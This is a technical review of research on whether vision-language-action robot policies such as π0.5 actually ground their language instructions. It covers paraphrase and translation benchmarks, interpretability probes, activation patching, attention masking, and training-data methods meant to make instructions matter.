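If an agent treats an instruction as a label, it could fail to recognize the instruction after a small change in wording. LIBERO-Para tests this by rewording the ten Goal instructions without changing the tasks. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), LIBERO-Para has 4,092 rewordings, of which 870 change the description of the action, 259 change how the instruction refers to an object, and 2,963 change both.

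In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six VLAs and world-action models on LIBERO-Para. The models' average scores on ordinary LIBERO differed by less than 2 points, but on LIBERO-Para they ranged from 51.2% for FastWAM to 82.2% for UnifoLM-VLA-0. π0.5 scored 71.3%. VLA-Adapter, a small model listed in *CoBoVLA* (2026), loses even more, falling from 98.2% on the original Goal instructions to 46.3%. It scores lower still, 36.1, on a measure that gives more credit for rewordings further from the original, so its successes came disproportionately from the closer ones.

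In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) looked for the smallest changes to an instruction that affect success. π0.5 turned on a stove in 100% of trials when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 points on another task. The effects can also be hard to predict. For π0, adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised π0's success by 44 points.

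These examples are deliberately extreme. A language model picked promising pairs of phrases from earlier results, and Watts and Cui reported the ones with large differences. Such differences were much more common among tasks in π0.5's fine-tuning data, where 44% of the pairs they tested showed a statistically significant gap of at least 18 points. Among other LIBERO tasks, only 5% did, about what chance would produce.

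Deliberately convoluted wording produced the same split, reducing π0.5's success from 97% to 47% on tasks from the fine-tuning data but only from 52% to 48% on the others. Fine-tuning had apparently made the model depend on particular phrases for the tasks it learned.

### Instructions in other languages

In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. They report that success fell by 30 to 50 percent. The table compares their results with Fang and colleagues' success rates (in percent) for blank instructions. Each range runs from the worst of the nine languages to the best.

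| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT: English | OpenVLA-OFT: translated | OpenVLA-OFT: blank | π0.5: English | π0.5: translated | π0.5: blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 | 49.2–64.0 | 83.2 | 97.8 | 67.8–75.4 | 68.2 |
| Object | 98.4 | 73.2–97.8 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 67.8–80.8 | 56.6 |
| Goal | 97.9 | 6.4–15.2 | 10.0 | 97.6 | 11.4–16.8 | 10.2 |
| Long | 94.5 | 65.0–84.4 | 85.0 | 93.4 | 70.8–77.6 | 71.6 |

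Outside the Object suite, π0.5 did little better with a translated instruction than with a blank one. In Goal, both models scored close to the 10% expected from guessing, so the high scores elsewhere don't show that they understood the translations.

OpenVLA-OFT did worse with translated instructions than with blank ones in Spatial, so the wording of an instruction can affect even a model with a strong scene shortcut. *Beyond English* (2026) also found that VLAs trained mainly on English instructions do noticeably worse in other languages.

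### Why some tests find deafness and others find sensitivity

Zhou and colleagues found that a robot moved in nearly the same way when they replaced its instruction with nonsense, while Watts and Cui found that changing one noun could make a robot fail almost every time. Both findings can hold for the same model. With Spanish instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.8% of trials in the Object suite and 11.2% in the Goal suite. Its knowledge of Spanish was the same in both suites, but it needed the instruction to identify the task only in Goal.

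A model's score for "language robustness" also depends on how the testers built the rewordings. Wang and colleagues found that the same six models averaged 70.9% on LIBERO-Para and 84.3% on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus. The models' rankings also differed between the two tests, with a rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, came second on LIBERO-Plus and fifth on LIBERO-Para. Six models are too few for a precise correlation.

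Part of the gap is probably because LIBERO-Para uses only Goal tasks, while LIBERO-Plus also includes suites in which the scene reveals the task. Rewordings also differ greatly in difficulty. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) gives several versions of an instruction to put a black bowl on a plate. One mostly replaces the verbs, with "retrieve" for "pick up" and "settle" for "place". Another turns the command into a statement that there is a black bowl and "its new spot is on the plate". A policy that recognizes a few nouns might handle the first but fail on the second.

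Rewording an instruction doesn't show whether a robot connects the words to the image. A robot that still succeeds may not need the instruction, or the new wording may be close enough to the label for the right movement. If the robot fails after a small change in wording, the words do influence its movement, but a lookup table of sentences and movements would fail in the same way. Moving the named object is a better test of grounding because the correct movement then depends on both the words and the current image.

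### Rewriting requests into familiar words

Watts and Cui's remedy leaves the robot's policy unchanged and rewords the user's request into phrasing that works. They tested many phrasings on the robot and had a language model summarize the results as 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" instead of "dish" and replacing "onto" with "on". Before each trial, another language model rewrites the request once using these rules.

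They tested the method on π0 with 12 simulated tasks that weren't used to make the rules. The requests included 363 phrases from people who had watched videos of the tasks without seeing the official instructions. π0 succeeded in 23.0% of trials with the original requests and about 28% with the rewritten ones. The best type of rules improved the success rate by 16% to 27% in relative terms, depending on the kind of request. This version of π0 had already been trained on reworded instructions, so more varied training phrases hadn't removed the problem.

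Some of the gain came from rewriting alone. For requests written by a language model, a rewriter with the rules did only 5% to 7% better, in relative terms, than one with a single generic rule. The rules mattered more for convoluted requests, where the difference was 23% to 29%.

For π0.5 on LIBERO, rewriting requests raised the success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks in the fine-tuning data. Much of the benefit came from a few substitutions. Replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove" raised success by 45 points on the roughly 9 out of 200 requests that used those words. On tasks outside the fine-tuning data, the rewriting rules made no measurable difference, although a search through many phrasings had found some that raised success from 52% to 66%.

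The rewriting takes roughly 4 to 20 seconds before the robot moves, depending on the language model, and adds no delay after that. Watts and Cui tested it only in simulation. Rewriting can replace an unfamiliar word with one that the policy associates with the right movement, but it leaves the policy unchanged, so there is no reason to expect it to help when the named object is far from where it was in training.

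## Where the instruction loses influence inside the network

When a robot goes to the wrong object, the instruction may have lost its influence at one of three points. The network may never have taken in the new request. It may have taken in the words without connecting the object's name to the object in the image. Or it may have made that connection, but something else in the network still determined the movement. The arm can end up in the same wrong place in all three cases, so researchers have to examine the network's internal states to tell them apart. Some tools only observe these states and can show that information is present, while others alter the computation and can show whether that information affects the movement.

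### Can a classifier recover the request?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal states. They record the states for many inputs, label each state with a fact such as which object the instruction names, and check whether a weighted sum of the state's values predicts the label for new inputs. If it does, the states contain that information, but the network may not use it.

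In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. They kept the scenes of LIBERO's Object suite unchanged but asked for a different object. Depending on the model, the arm went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the new one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On a real robot, π0.5 went for the new object in 10.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 4.2%.

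They then probed the two VLAs on ten simulated scenes and six real ones, with six possible requests per scene. For each scene and request, they averaged the internal states at the positions of the instruction's words. Probes on these averages identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning.

This is an easy test, because the object's name entered the network at those positions. It mainly shows that later layers don't erase the name. The probes could also identify the scene from the same positions, which is more informative. All six real scenes had the same six instructions, so the words alone couldn't reveal the scene, and the network must have mixed in information from the image.

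*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) probed five VLAs in a study with more than 420,000 trials. In every model, a probe on the late layers identified the kind of instruction the model had received, such as the correct one or an empty one, with over 99% accuracy. A network can distinguish sentences without finding any object in the image, so this result doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the models' visual grounding is intact.

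The request also reaches the part of the network that generates the movement. Jiang and colleagues converted the action generator's intermediate states into provisional movements, layer by layer, and compared these across instructions while keeping the images, the robot's position and the starting noise the same. In all four models, the movement generally changed least when the instruction named something outside the scene, more when it named another visible object, and most when it was a random sentence. The comparison comes from one trial per model and measures how much the movement changed, not whether it changed toward the requested object. Still, a network that didn't process the new words wouldn't produce this pattern.

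### Does the name lead to the object?

An attention map shows how much weight one token gives to each of the others. If the token for "butter" gives most of its weight to the image patches that show the butter, the network has probably connected the name to the object. Like a probe, the map can't show whether this connection affects the movement.

Zhang and colleagues moved nine objects and measured the attention from each object's name in the instruction to the image patches at its new position. In π0.5, those patches received 6.4 times the average attention for the image, but only 1.3 times the average when the instruction named a different object. In π0, π0-FAST, SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, they received 0.8 to 1.5 times the average even when the instruction named the moved object, so there was little sign that these models connected the name to the object.

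This difference already existed before fine-tuning on LIBERO. The three π models are built on the same VLM, PaliGemma, in which attention from an object's name follows the object when it moves. π0.5 still had this ability after its general robot training, while π0 and π0-FAST had lost it. π0.5's broader training mix, which includes web images, may have helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

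Jiang and colleagues give an example that seems to contradict this. When they changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, π0.5's attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm picked that up. The choice of object may explain the conflict, because π0.5 apparently connects some names to their objects but not others. In each of ten images that Zhang and colleagues examined, some other object's name drew more attention to the BBQ sauce than "BBQ sauce" did. For alphabet soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice, the object's own name drew the most attention in every image.

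Attention is less useful for measuring how much the instruction matters overall. Jiang and colleagues added up how much each type of input contributes to the action tokens through attention. In π0.5, the instruction's share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, 10% on the real robot and under 2% on RoboTwin. They call these contributions weak, but the share barely varies within LIBERO, even though π0.5 depends almost completely on the instruction in the Goal suite and much less in the other suites. A small share can evidently be enough for the instruction to determine the task.

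### Copying internal states from one run to another

Activation patching can show which internal states cause a robot arm's movement. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some internal states from one run into the other, and see how the movement changes. If the arm moves as it would with the other input, the copied states contain information that the rest of the network uses.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (Swann, Papillon et al., 2026) applied this to the VLAs π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. It used 13 pairs of household objects in scenes where only the instruction determines which object the robot should pick up.

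Suppose the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. States copied from another run could contain the arrangement of the objects, the identity of the requested object, or the place to reach for. The researchers used three kinds of other run, so that each possibility predicts a different pattern of movements:

| What the copied states contain | Other run: banana requested, objects swapped | Other run: banana requested, same arrangement | Other run: apple requested, objects swapped |
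|---|---|---|---|
| The arrangement | Arm goes right | Arm goes left | Arm goes right |
| The requested object | Arm goes right | Arm goes right | Arm goes left |
| The place to reach for | Arm goes left | Arm goes right | Arm goes right |

They measured how far copying moved the arm's path toward the path it would take to the other object:

$$E=\frac{(q-p)\cdot(r-p)}{|r-p|^{2}}$$

Here $p$ is the original path, $q$ is the path after copying, and $r$ is the path to the other object in the original scene, each written as one list of positions. $E$ is 0 if copying has no effect and 1 if it redirects the arm completely.

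In the early layers, the token for the object's name carried the identity of the requested object. Copying "banana" sent the arm to wherever the banana was in the original scene. In later layers, the text tokens carried the location to reach for. Copying them redirected the arm even when both runs had the same instruction and differed only in the arrangement. Some of these tokens have no spatial meaning. At one layer of MolmoAct2, copying only the object's name, a period and two instances of "the" had 89% of the effect of copying all the text.

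The action expert received the target location mainly through a narrow band of layers. Copying its input at three neighboring layers moved π0.5's path more than 70% of the way to the other object. When the researchers changed both the request and the arrangement but kept the target location the same, the path shifted by at most about 2%. By this point, the network was passing on a location to reach for rather than the object's name.

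The models differ in where they combine words and images. In π0.5, image tokens can attend to the instruction, and they also encoded the requested object's location. In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, the images come first and can't attend to the words after them, so the text tokens have to combine the two. These results cover only the start of a trial with two objects, but they show that the models can use an object's name to identify its location.

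Grant and colleagues copied states much closer to the motor output. They recorded the last two layers of π0.5's action expert during one task, then wrote those states into the same layers while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. The arm followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 trials. On a real arm, this happened in all 26 trials with one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the pair reversed. When they moved the first task's object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials.

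The researchers conclude that the policy's movements are tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why small changes to a scene make VLAs fail. But states this close to the output should already describe a particular movement, so copying them should repeat it. Without the copied states, the same policy went to the displaced object, so it could use the image to choose its destination. The effect also varied by model and measure. It was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, but the GR00T figure fell to 6.7% when the researchers compared the hand's velocity instead of the commanded movements.

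Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction in LIBERO's Goal suite, and it succeeded in 6% of trials. When they copied in the VLM's states from a run with the correct instruction, success rose to 80%. They present this as evidence that vision dominates, but the copied states could also contain the instruction, since that run included it. The result fits better with another of their conclusions, that the VLM selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement.

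### Blocking one route at a time

Attention masking also tests causes, by preventing some tokens from attending to others while leaving the input unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used it to separate two routes by which the instruction can reach π0.5's movements:

- **Through the image:** image tokens attend to the instruction, and action tokens then attend to those image tokens. This route can mark the named object in the current scene.
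- **Directly:** action tokens attend to the instruction tokens themselves.

They reused their five Object tasks with swapped objects. If π0.5 finds the object but doesn't use that information, blocking the image route should change nothing. If π0.5 uses the image route, blocking it should make π0.5 reach the object less often. If the direct route works against the image route, blocking the direct route should make π0.5 reach the object more often.

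A stricter count left out reaches in the two tasks where the object had moved to a position used in training for other tasks. By that count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials.

| Route left open | Reached the moved object | Went to its training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Direct only | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Through the image only | 64 | 61 | 81 |
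| Neither | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(There can be more completed tasks than reaches because the completed tasks include the two for which the researchers didn't count reaches.)

Blocking the image route eliminated all 29 reaches to the moved object, so π0.5 had been using that route to find it. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the reaches and roughly halved the trips to the old place, so that route had been pulling the arm toward the old place. Only 4 reaches remained when both routes were blocked, so the additional reaches depended on the image route. π0.5 was therefore using its grounding, but the direct route often overrode it.

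In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked, so blocking it hadn't simply disrupted the network. In a larger repeat, it reached the object in 249 of 250 trials with the direct route blocked and in 213 of 250 with the image route blocked. When an object is where it was in training, both routes lead π0.5 to the same place, so the conflict between them doesn't show.

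In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) had already blocked similar routes on the original LIBERO tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, removing the action expert's direct access to the instruction had little effect, while disrupting the exchange between image and language tokens could do far more damage. The objects were in their usual places, so this test couldn't show that the direct route misdirects the arm when they are moved.

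Zhang and colleagues also tested what the direct route carries by letting the action tokens attend to one instruction and the image tokens to another. In one task, the image tokens received the real request, for orange juice. When the action tokens received the same request or none, the arm never went to the place where a second object had been in training. When they received a request for that second object, the arm went there in 16 of 50 trials. It went there in all 50 when the action tokens received that request and the image tokens received no instruction, compared with 30 when neither received one. The direct route can therefore send the arm to a place learned in training, even when the image tokens receive a request for a different object.

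This explains only part of π0.5's failures. Even without the direct route, the arm went to the old place in 61 of 200 trials. For objects such as the BBQ sauce, where the name doesn't lead to the right part of the image, the direct route may have little grounding to override.

π0 responds differently. Without the direct route, its gripper closed at the training place in 198 of 200 trials, compared with 197 before, and neither cut produced a single counted reach. The reason seems to lie in its image tokens. When the researchers replaced one object's name with another in π0.5's instruction, the image tokens for the two named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as those for the rest of the image. In π0, they changed only about half as much as the rest. π0's image route doesn't single out the named object, so blocking the direct route can't release a correct movement.

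Blocking the image route in π0 sent 72 of 200 grasps to the other training location in the Object suite. The model's image tokens therefore seem to help carry the memory of where an object used to be, so the image route doesn't always provide grounding.

The direct route isn't necessarily a shortcut either. In Swann and colleagues' scenes, the text tokens carried the object's current place. π0.5's text tokens can attend to the image, so in principle they could also carry the new place of a moved object in LIBERO. But with only the direct route open, π0.5 never reached the moved object in a counted trial. A likely reason is that the remembered place was always correct in the Object suite's demonstrations.

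### The gap between answering and acting

A robot may move incorrectly even when its model understands the scene well enough to answer a question about it. In RoboFollow, Guo and colleagues compared question answering with action and found that about half the trials failed even when the model answered correctly. This result doesn't show where in the network the fault lies, because the verbal answer and the movement come from different outputs.

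Fine-tuning may contribute to this gap. Jiang and colleagues split π0.5's internal states for the instructions into 12 components and estimated how much of each component's variation came from the scene alone and how much from the requested object alone. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, all 12 components depended more on the scene and less on the requested object at every layer they analyzed from the second onward. A probe can still recover the object's name from such states because it can detect small differences that have little effect on the movement. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that this shift causes the failures, and they didn't intervene to test it.

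### Why the studies disagree

Some conclusions depend on whether the scene already identifies the task. An earlier abstract from Grant and colleagues reported, from more than 25,000 trials on three models, that empty instructions did not change success rates and that vision completely dominated language. The current version contradicts this. It shows that the effect varies by suite, as do Fang and colleagues' blank-instruction tests. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate falls to 5.8% in Goal and 31.6% in Object.

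How much a model relies on the instruction also depends on its training. SmolVLA never succeeded in 500 Object trials with an empty instruction, even though the scenes reveal the task. A version trained for another benchmark, MetaWorld, succeeded in 82% of the easy tasks there with an empty instruction and 85% with a normal one.

A disagreement about π0.5 is harder to resolve. When the request changed in Object scenes, Jiang and colleagues found that the arm went for the scene's original object in 86.5% of trials. Zhang and colleagues found that it usually went to the place where the newly requested object had stood in training. The choice of requests may explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues requested only objects whose training place differed from the original target's, while Jiang and colleagues requested every other object in each scene. When the two objects share a training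 place, an arm that goes to the new object's training place also ends up at the original target.

But remembered places can't explain everything. When the two training places differ, a policy that follows remembered places should often go to a third object that now stands at the remembered place. In the results from Jiang and colleagues, the original and requested objects account for 99.5% of trials, which leaves at most 0.5% for a third. The two groups also scored trials differently, one by the object the arm approached and the other by where the gripper first closed, and they may have used different versions of π0.5. Running both sets of requests on the same version would show whether it has one dominant shortcut or switches between the two.

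## Changing the training data so that the instruction matters

A policy has to use its instruction when the training data shows the same scene with different instructions that require different movements. VQA v2 applies the same idea to images by pairing a question with two similar photos that have different answers, so a model has to use the photo.

The training data has to pair the same scene with different instructions, because *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* showed that learning to depend on words in one scene doesn't make a policy use them in another.

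Training on several instructions per scene discourages a model from ignoring the instruction, but the model can still learn to ignore the scene. To discourage that too, the objects have to move between demonstrations. RoboFollow's training data has few layouts, and π0 never went for the correct block after two objects swapped places. The InstructMove data from Zhao and colleagues varies both the instructions and the layouts, and π0.5 usually reached a newly requested object, even in new scenes.

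Recording such data takes a lot of operator time, so researchers have tried to get the variety from existing recordings. Writing another instruction for a recorded scene is easy, but nobody recorded the movement that would carry it out.

### CAST: inventing a request and a movement to match

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generate the missing movement as well as the new instruction. They developed the method mainly for small wheeled robots that drive through buildings and parks:

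1. A program cuts each recorded drive into segments and labels them, based on the robot's path, with one of six short commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. Most of these recordings have no instructions, so a VLM (Gemini 2.5 Pro) looks at the images and writes instructions that the drive would have fulfilled. It then removes those that contradict the short commands.
3. At the boundary between two segments, the VLM proposes something else the robot could have done. If the robot turned right toward a hallway, the new instruction might be to go to the door on the left, with the short command "turn left".
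4. A small separate policy turns the image and the short command into the next eight steps of movement. It can do this reliably because the commands in its training data came from the movements themselves.
5. The new instruction and movement join the training data, attached to the original image.

The same image now appears with several instructions and several movements. If $o$ is the image, $\ell$ the instruction, $a$ the movement and $c$ the short command, the information that the instruction adds about the movement has a lower limit:

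$$I(a;\ell\mid o)\ge H(c\mid o)-H(c\mid \ell,o)$$

Suppose an image is paired equally often with three instructions, each calling for a different first command. The first term is then $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits. If the instruction always determines the command, the second term is 0, so the instruction adds at least 1.58 bits, compared with none if the data contained only the original drive.

Many of the invented labels are wrong. Eleven people checked 440 labels and judged about 70% of the invented alternatives correct, compared with 60% of the descriptions of what the robot actually did. The VLM usually named real objects but was often wrong about how the robot moved relative to them, and some invented movements would have ended in a collision.

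Glossop and colleagues trained a VLA on 16,000 drives and 86,000 invented endings, and an otherwise identical one without the endings. They gave both models 27 instructions in a hallway, a kitchen area and a park, with five trials each:

| Instruction | With invented endings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a named object | 24 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Keep moving along or between things | 27 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
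| Move relative to a landmark | 17 of 45 | 14 of 45 |

The totals are 50% and 17%, a wider gap than the 27% in the paper's text. The last row includes an odd exception, where the model without invented endings succeeded in all ten trials that required passing a pillar on the left or the right, while the other model succeeded in two.

The data seems to have mattered more than the VLM inside the policy. A smaller network without a VLM, trained on the CAST data, succeeded in 44 of 135 trials, almost twice as many as the VLA trained without invented endings. When a VLM chose the short commands while the robot was driving, the robot succeeded in only 26.

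CAST creates new movements but no new images, so the training data doesn't show what the robot would see after setting off on the alternative route. This may be one reason the robot coped badly with interruptions, and slow replanning may be another. When a person walked in front of it, success fell from 63% to about 40%, often because the robot avoided the person and then didn't return to its task.

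The researchers also applied CAST to a robot arm, adding 500,000 invented instructions and movements to the 60,000 recordings in BridgeDataV2. When the table held only the objects needed for the task, the VLAs with and without the additions did about equally well, with 35 and 32 successes in 60 trials. With other objects on the table, the individual results add up to 32 and 19. (The paper prints 35 instead of 32, and its claim of doubled success is too high.)

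In three of the tasks, the ordinary VLA was asked to put a mushroom on a plate, in a pot or on a cloth. In ten trials of each, it succeeded eight times with the plate and never with the pot or the cloth. A habit of using the plate would explain this, although the counts don't show where the mushroom went in the failed trials. The VLA trained with CAST succeeded four times with the plate, eight with the pot and two with the cloth.

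### New demonstrations in familiar scenes

Hou and Zhao produced real demonstrations instead of invented endings. A scripted controller performed some of the new LangGap tasks in unchanged LIBERO scenes, and the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on the results. They then tested the model on the tasks they had added:

| New tasks in training | LIBERO's 40 tasks also in training | Success before | Success after |
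|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 | Only one of them | 0% | 28% |
| 5 | Yes | 0% | 4% |
| 16 | No | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 | Yes | 26.2% | 27.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives the first starting value as 0%.)

The 90% success rate shows that π0.5 could learn the movement, but not that it learned to use the instruction, because a policy trained on a single task can succeed by always doing that task. With five new tasks, success rose to 28%, but it fell to 4% when LIBERO's own demonstrations were added back to the training data. The new tasks were then a small minority of the data, like the left and right cups in Fang and colleagues' experiment.

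The new demonstrations didn't help with other requests either. After training on 16 new tasks and all the original LIBERO tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 20.4% of trials across the 59 LangGap tasks, compared with 21.4% before. Its success rate on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 93.8% to 85.5%.

Hou and Zhao attribute the poor results with many tasks to a fundamental limitation of current VLAs. That is hard to reconcile with RoboFollow, where π0.5 learned 16 spatial tasks in one scene almost perfectly. The training method may explain the difference, since Hou and Zhao trained a small set of added weights on a single graphics card, with only eight examples per update. They also ran few trials, 50 for the five tasks and 80 for the sixteen.

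### Learning from wrong pairs

Instead of generating correct movements for new instructions, researchers can use existing recordings to teach a policy which pairs of instruction and movement are wrong. Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *CounterAlign*, create wrong pairs by combining a recorded movement with an instruction from another recording. They train one classifier, $D_{\text{rel}}$, to distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones, and another, $D_{\text{adv}}$, to distinguish the demonstrator's movements from the policy's. Together, the two give a reward:

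$$r=(1-w)\log D_{\text{adv}}+w\log D_{\text{rel}}$$

The reward is highest when the movement looks like a demonstrator's and fits the instruction, and $w$ sets the balance between the two. The policy then learns by offline reinforcement learning, which uses rewards but no new trials. It imitates the original demonstrations again, giving more weight to the stretches of movement that score higher under the learned reward.

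A mismatched instruction and movement can still be a correct pair, because "put the bottle on the rack" and "put the bottle in the cabinet" both begin with a reach for the bottle. Kondoh and colleagues therefore skip instructions that are too similar to the original. When they replace both the instruction and the movement, they treat the pair as possibly correct.

They tested the method with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO. These are average success rates over the four suites:

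| Training | Different task | Objects moved | Different-looking objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 25% | 27% | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning without mismatched pairs | 31% | 38% | 82% |
| Full method | 41% | 41% | 81% |

The first two values for imitation are close to the 26% and 27% that Chen and colleagues measured after correcting LIBERO-PRO's instructions, so the old error in the benchmark's code probably didn't distort this comparison. Reinforcement learning alone accounts for most of the gain when objects move. The mismatched pairs matter more when the task changes, adding about 10 points.

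The method needs no new recordings or human labels, but it requires training several additional networks. Even with it, π0.5 still fails more than half of the changed tasks. A wrong pair can lower the reward for moving toward the soup when the instruction asks for butter, but it doesn't demonstrate how to reach the butter in that scene. Kondoh and colleagues also report that a real robot completed 63% of subtasks on average, up from 48%. They moved the objects in those trials but kept the instructions the same, so the results don't show whether the robot would follow a new request.

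### Perturbing images and describing movements in detail

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, change the images and instructions only in ways that keep the recorded movement correct. They combine three changes:

- They insert a distracting object into the wrist camera's picture, away from the path of the grasp.
- They expand short instructions into descriptions of each step, including which hand moves, which object it grasps and where that object stands.
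- They add recordings of random movements and failed attempts, cut into segments and labeled with what the arm does in each. A failed attempt to pick up a bowl may contain a good example of moving an empty gripper to the left.

With each change, they fine-tuned π0.5 to put a named object into a named container and tested it in 50 new layouts on a real robot:

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
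| 500 demonstrations | 42% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% |
| Distracting objects added | 52% |
| Detailed descriptions added | 54% |
| Random and failed movements added | 56% |
| All three changes | 84% |

More text or more varied images alone don't explain the gain. Success was 44% with paraphrased instructions and also with equally long descriptions that included irrelevant details. Inserting the distracting objects anywhere, including in the path of the grasp, lowered success to 40%, because the recorded movement was then sometimes wrong.

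With only 50 layouts, the smaller differences are uncertain. Much of the overall gain also may not come from better use of the instruction. In a separate test that changed which object the robot should pick up, π0.5 chose the right one in 88% of trials with ordinary training and 90% with all three changes. The changes had larger effects on two other errors, reducing how often the robot went for a distracting object near the wrist camera from 68% of trials to 20%, and how often it lifted its gripper after grasping nothing from 82% to 24%.

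The starting value was already high, at 88%, probably because even the ordinary demonstrations made the instruction necessary. Each layout contained six objects and three containers drawn from a pool of 100 items, so combinations rarely repeated and the robot couldn't infer the task from a familiar scene.

Liu and colleagues did find a change in how the policy responds to words. They measured it with a score that doesn't require running the robot:

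$$\text{GF}=\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}$$

For language, $R$ measures how much the predicted movement changes when a paraphrase replaces the instruction, and should be 0. $S$ measures how much of the necessary change the policy makes when the instruction names another object, and should be 1. A policy that ignores the instruction has $R=0$ but also $S=0$, so it scores 0. The language score rose from 0.24 to 0.47 with detailed descriptions, and to 0.57 with all three changes. The average of this score and similar scores for images and the arm's own state had a rank correlation of 0.72 with failures on the robot, compared with 0.31 for task success.

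The method requires recordings of random and failed movements and an accurate description of every segment. It also can't teach a skill that the recordings don't contain. For example, if the robot has only ever grasped a bowl, labeling the grasp as a push doesn't teach it to push.

### Making the scene a less reliable clue

Sometimes the data contains all the necessary movements, but each one appears only with its own background or camera angle. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with task scrubbing, a method that keeps the recordings unchanged but changes how the network learns from them.

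During training, a small classifier tries to identify the task from the image tokens. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's error. The classifier learns to reduce this error, but the training procedure reverses the correction before it reaches the image encoder, so the encoder learns to increase it. The visual signs of the task keep shifting as a result, while the instruction remains a stable guide. The information doesn't disappear, since a new classifier could still identify the task after training.

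The test used two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own angle, and then swapped the angles. "Shortcut" here means that the arm attempted the task associated with the camera angle instead of the one in the instruction.

| Model | Success with swapped angles: ordinary → scrubbed | Shortcut: ordinary → scrubbed | Success with trained angles: ordinary → scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
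| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Gerigk and colleagues trained π0.5 three times, and in one run it still took the shortcut in about 90% of trials, a failure that isn't visible in the average. SmolVLA never took the shortcut, even with ordinary training, so the same data can affect models differently.

On a real robot, the method helped a SmolVLA variant that had to put a cup on the left or right. In training, the cup's color and the background both revealed the correct side. When the researchers swapped these clues, the ordinary policy always followed them, while the one trained with the method succeeded in every trial.

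Task scrubbing needs no new demonstrations, but it needs task labels and a suitable value of $w$ for each model and setting. Gerigk and colleagues chose $w$ partly based on success with the swapped clues, which a developer might not be able to measure in advance. They also tested only task pairs, so the method may work less well on a dataset with dozens of tasks.

*LA4VLA* (2026) takes a related approach, leaving images out of an early stage of training. In this stage, the policy learns to predict movements from the instruction and the arm's position. This can teach it how words relate to kinds of movement, but it must later learn from images how to find a named object.

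### Protecting what the VLM already knows

Better robot data may not help much if training damages the VLM's understanding of words and images. A common precaution is co-training, in which the model keeps answering questions about ordinary pictures while it learns to control a robot.

In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence (2025) identify another possible source of damage in models like π0. The action expert starts with random weights, and corrections for its training errors pass back into the VLM. They found that this harms the model's ability to follow commands. Freezing the VLM doesn't solve the problem, because its original representations don't contain enough information for robot control, and policies with a frozen VLM had a success rate of 0%.

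Their alternative, knowledge insulation, trains the two parts together but separates their corrections:

- The VLM learns to predict movements as discrete tokens, much as it predicts words, and also trains on ordinary image-and-text data.
- The action expert learns to turn the VLM's internal states into smooth movements by flow matching.
- The training procedure blocks the action expert's corrections from reaching the VLM.

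At run time, the robot uses only the action expert's movements. This avoids the delay of π0-FAST, which generates movements token by token and can replan only about 1.3 times a second, compared with 10 times for π0. In one example, when instructed to put a spoon in a bin, π0 picked up a piece of trash instead, π0-FAST succeeded very slowly, and the insulated model succeeded quickly.

Protecting the VLM doesn't remove shortcuts from the robot data, however. π0.5 uses a two-stage version of this approach, and it still often falls back on old tasks or places after fine-tuning. Dalal and colleagues built their own version of co-training with knowledge insulation, using a VLM with 0.5 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, their model never succeeded when objects swapped places. The VLM's small size may have contributed, but a model can keep its ability to answer questions about photos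 and still learn from LIBERO that each object has a fixed place.

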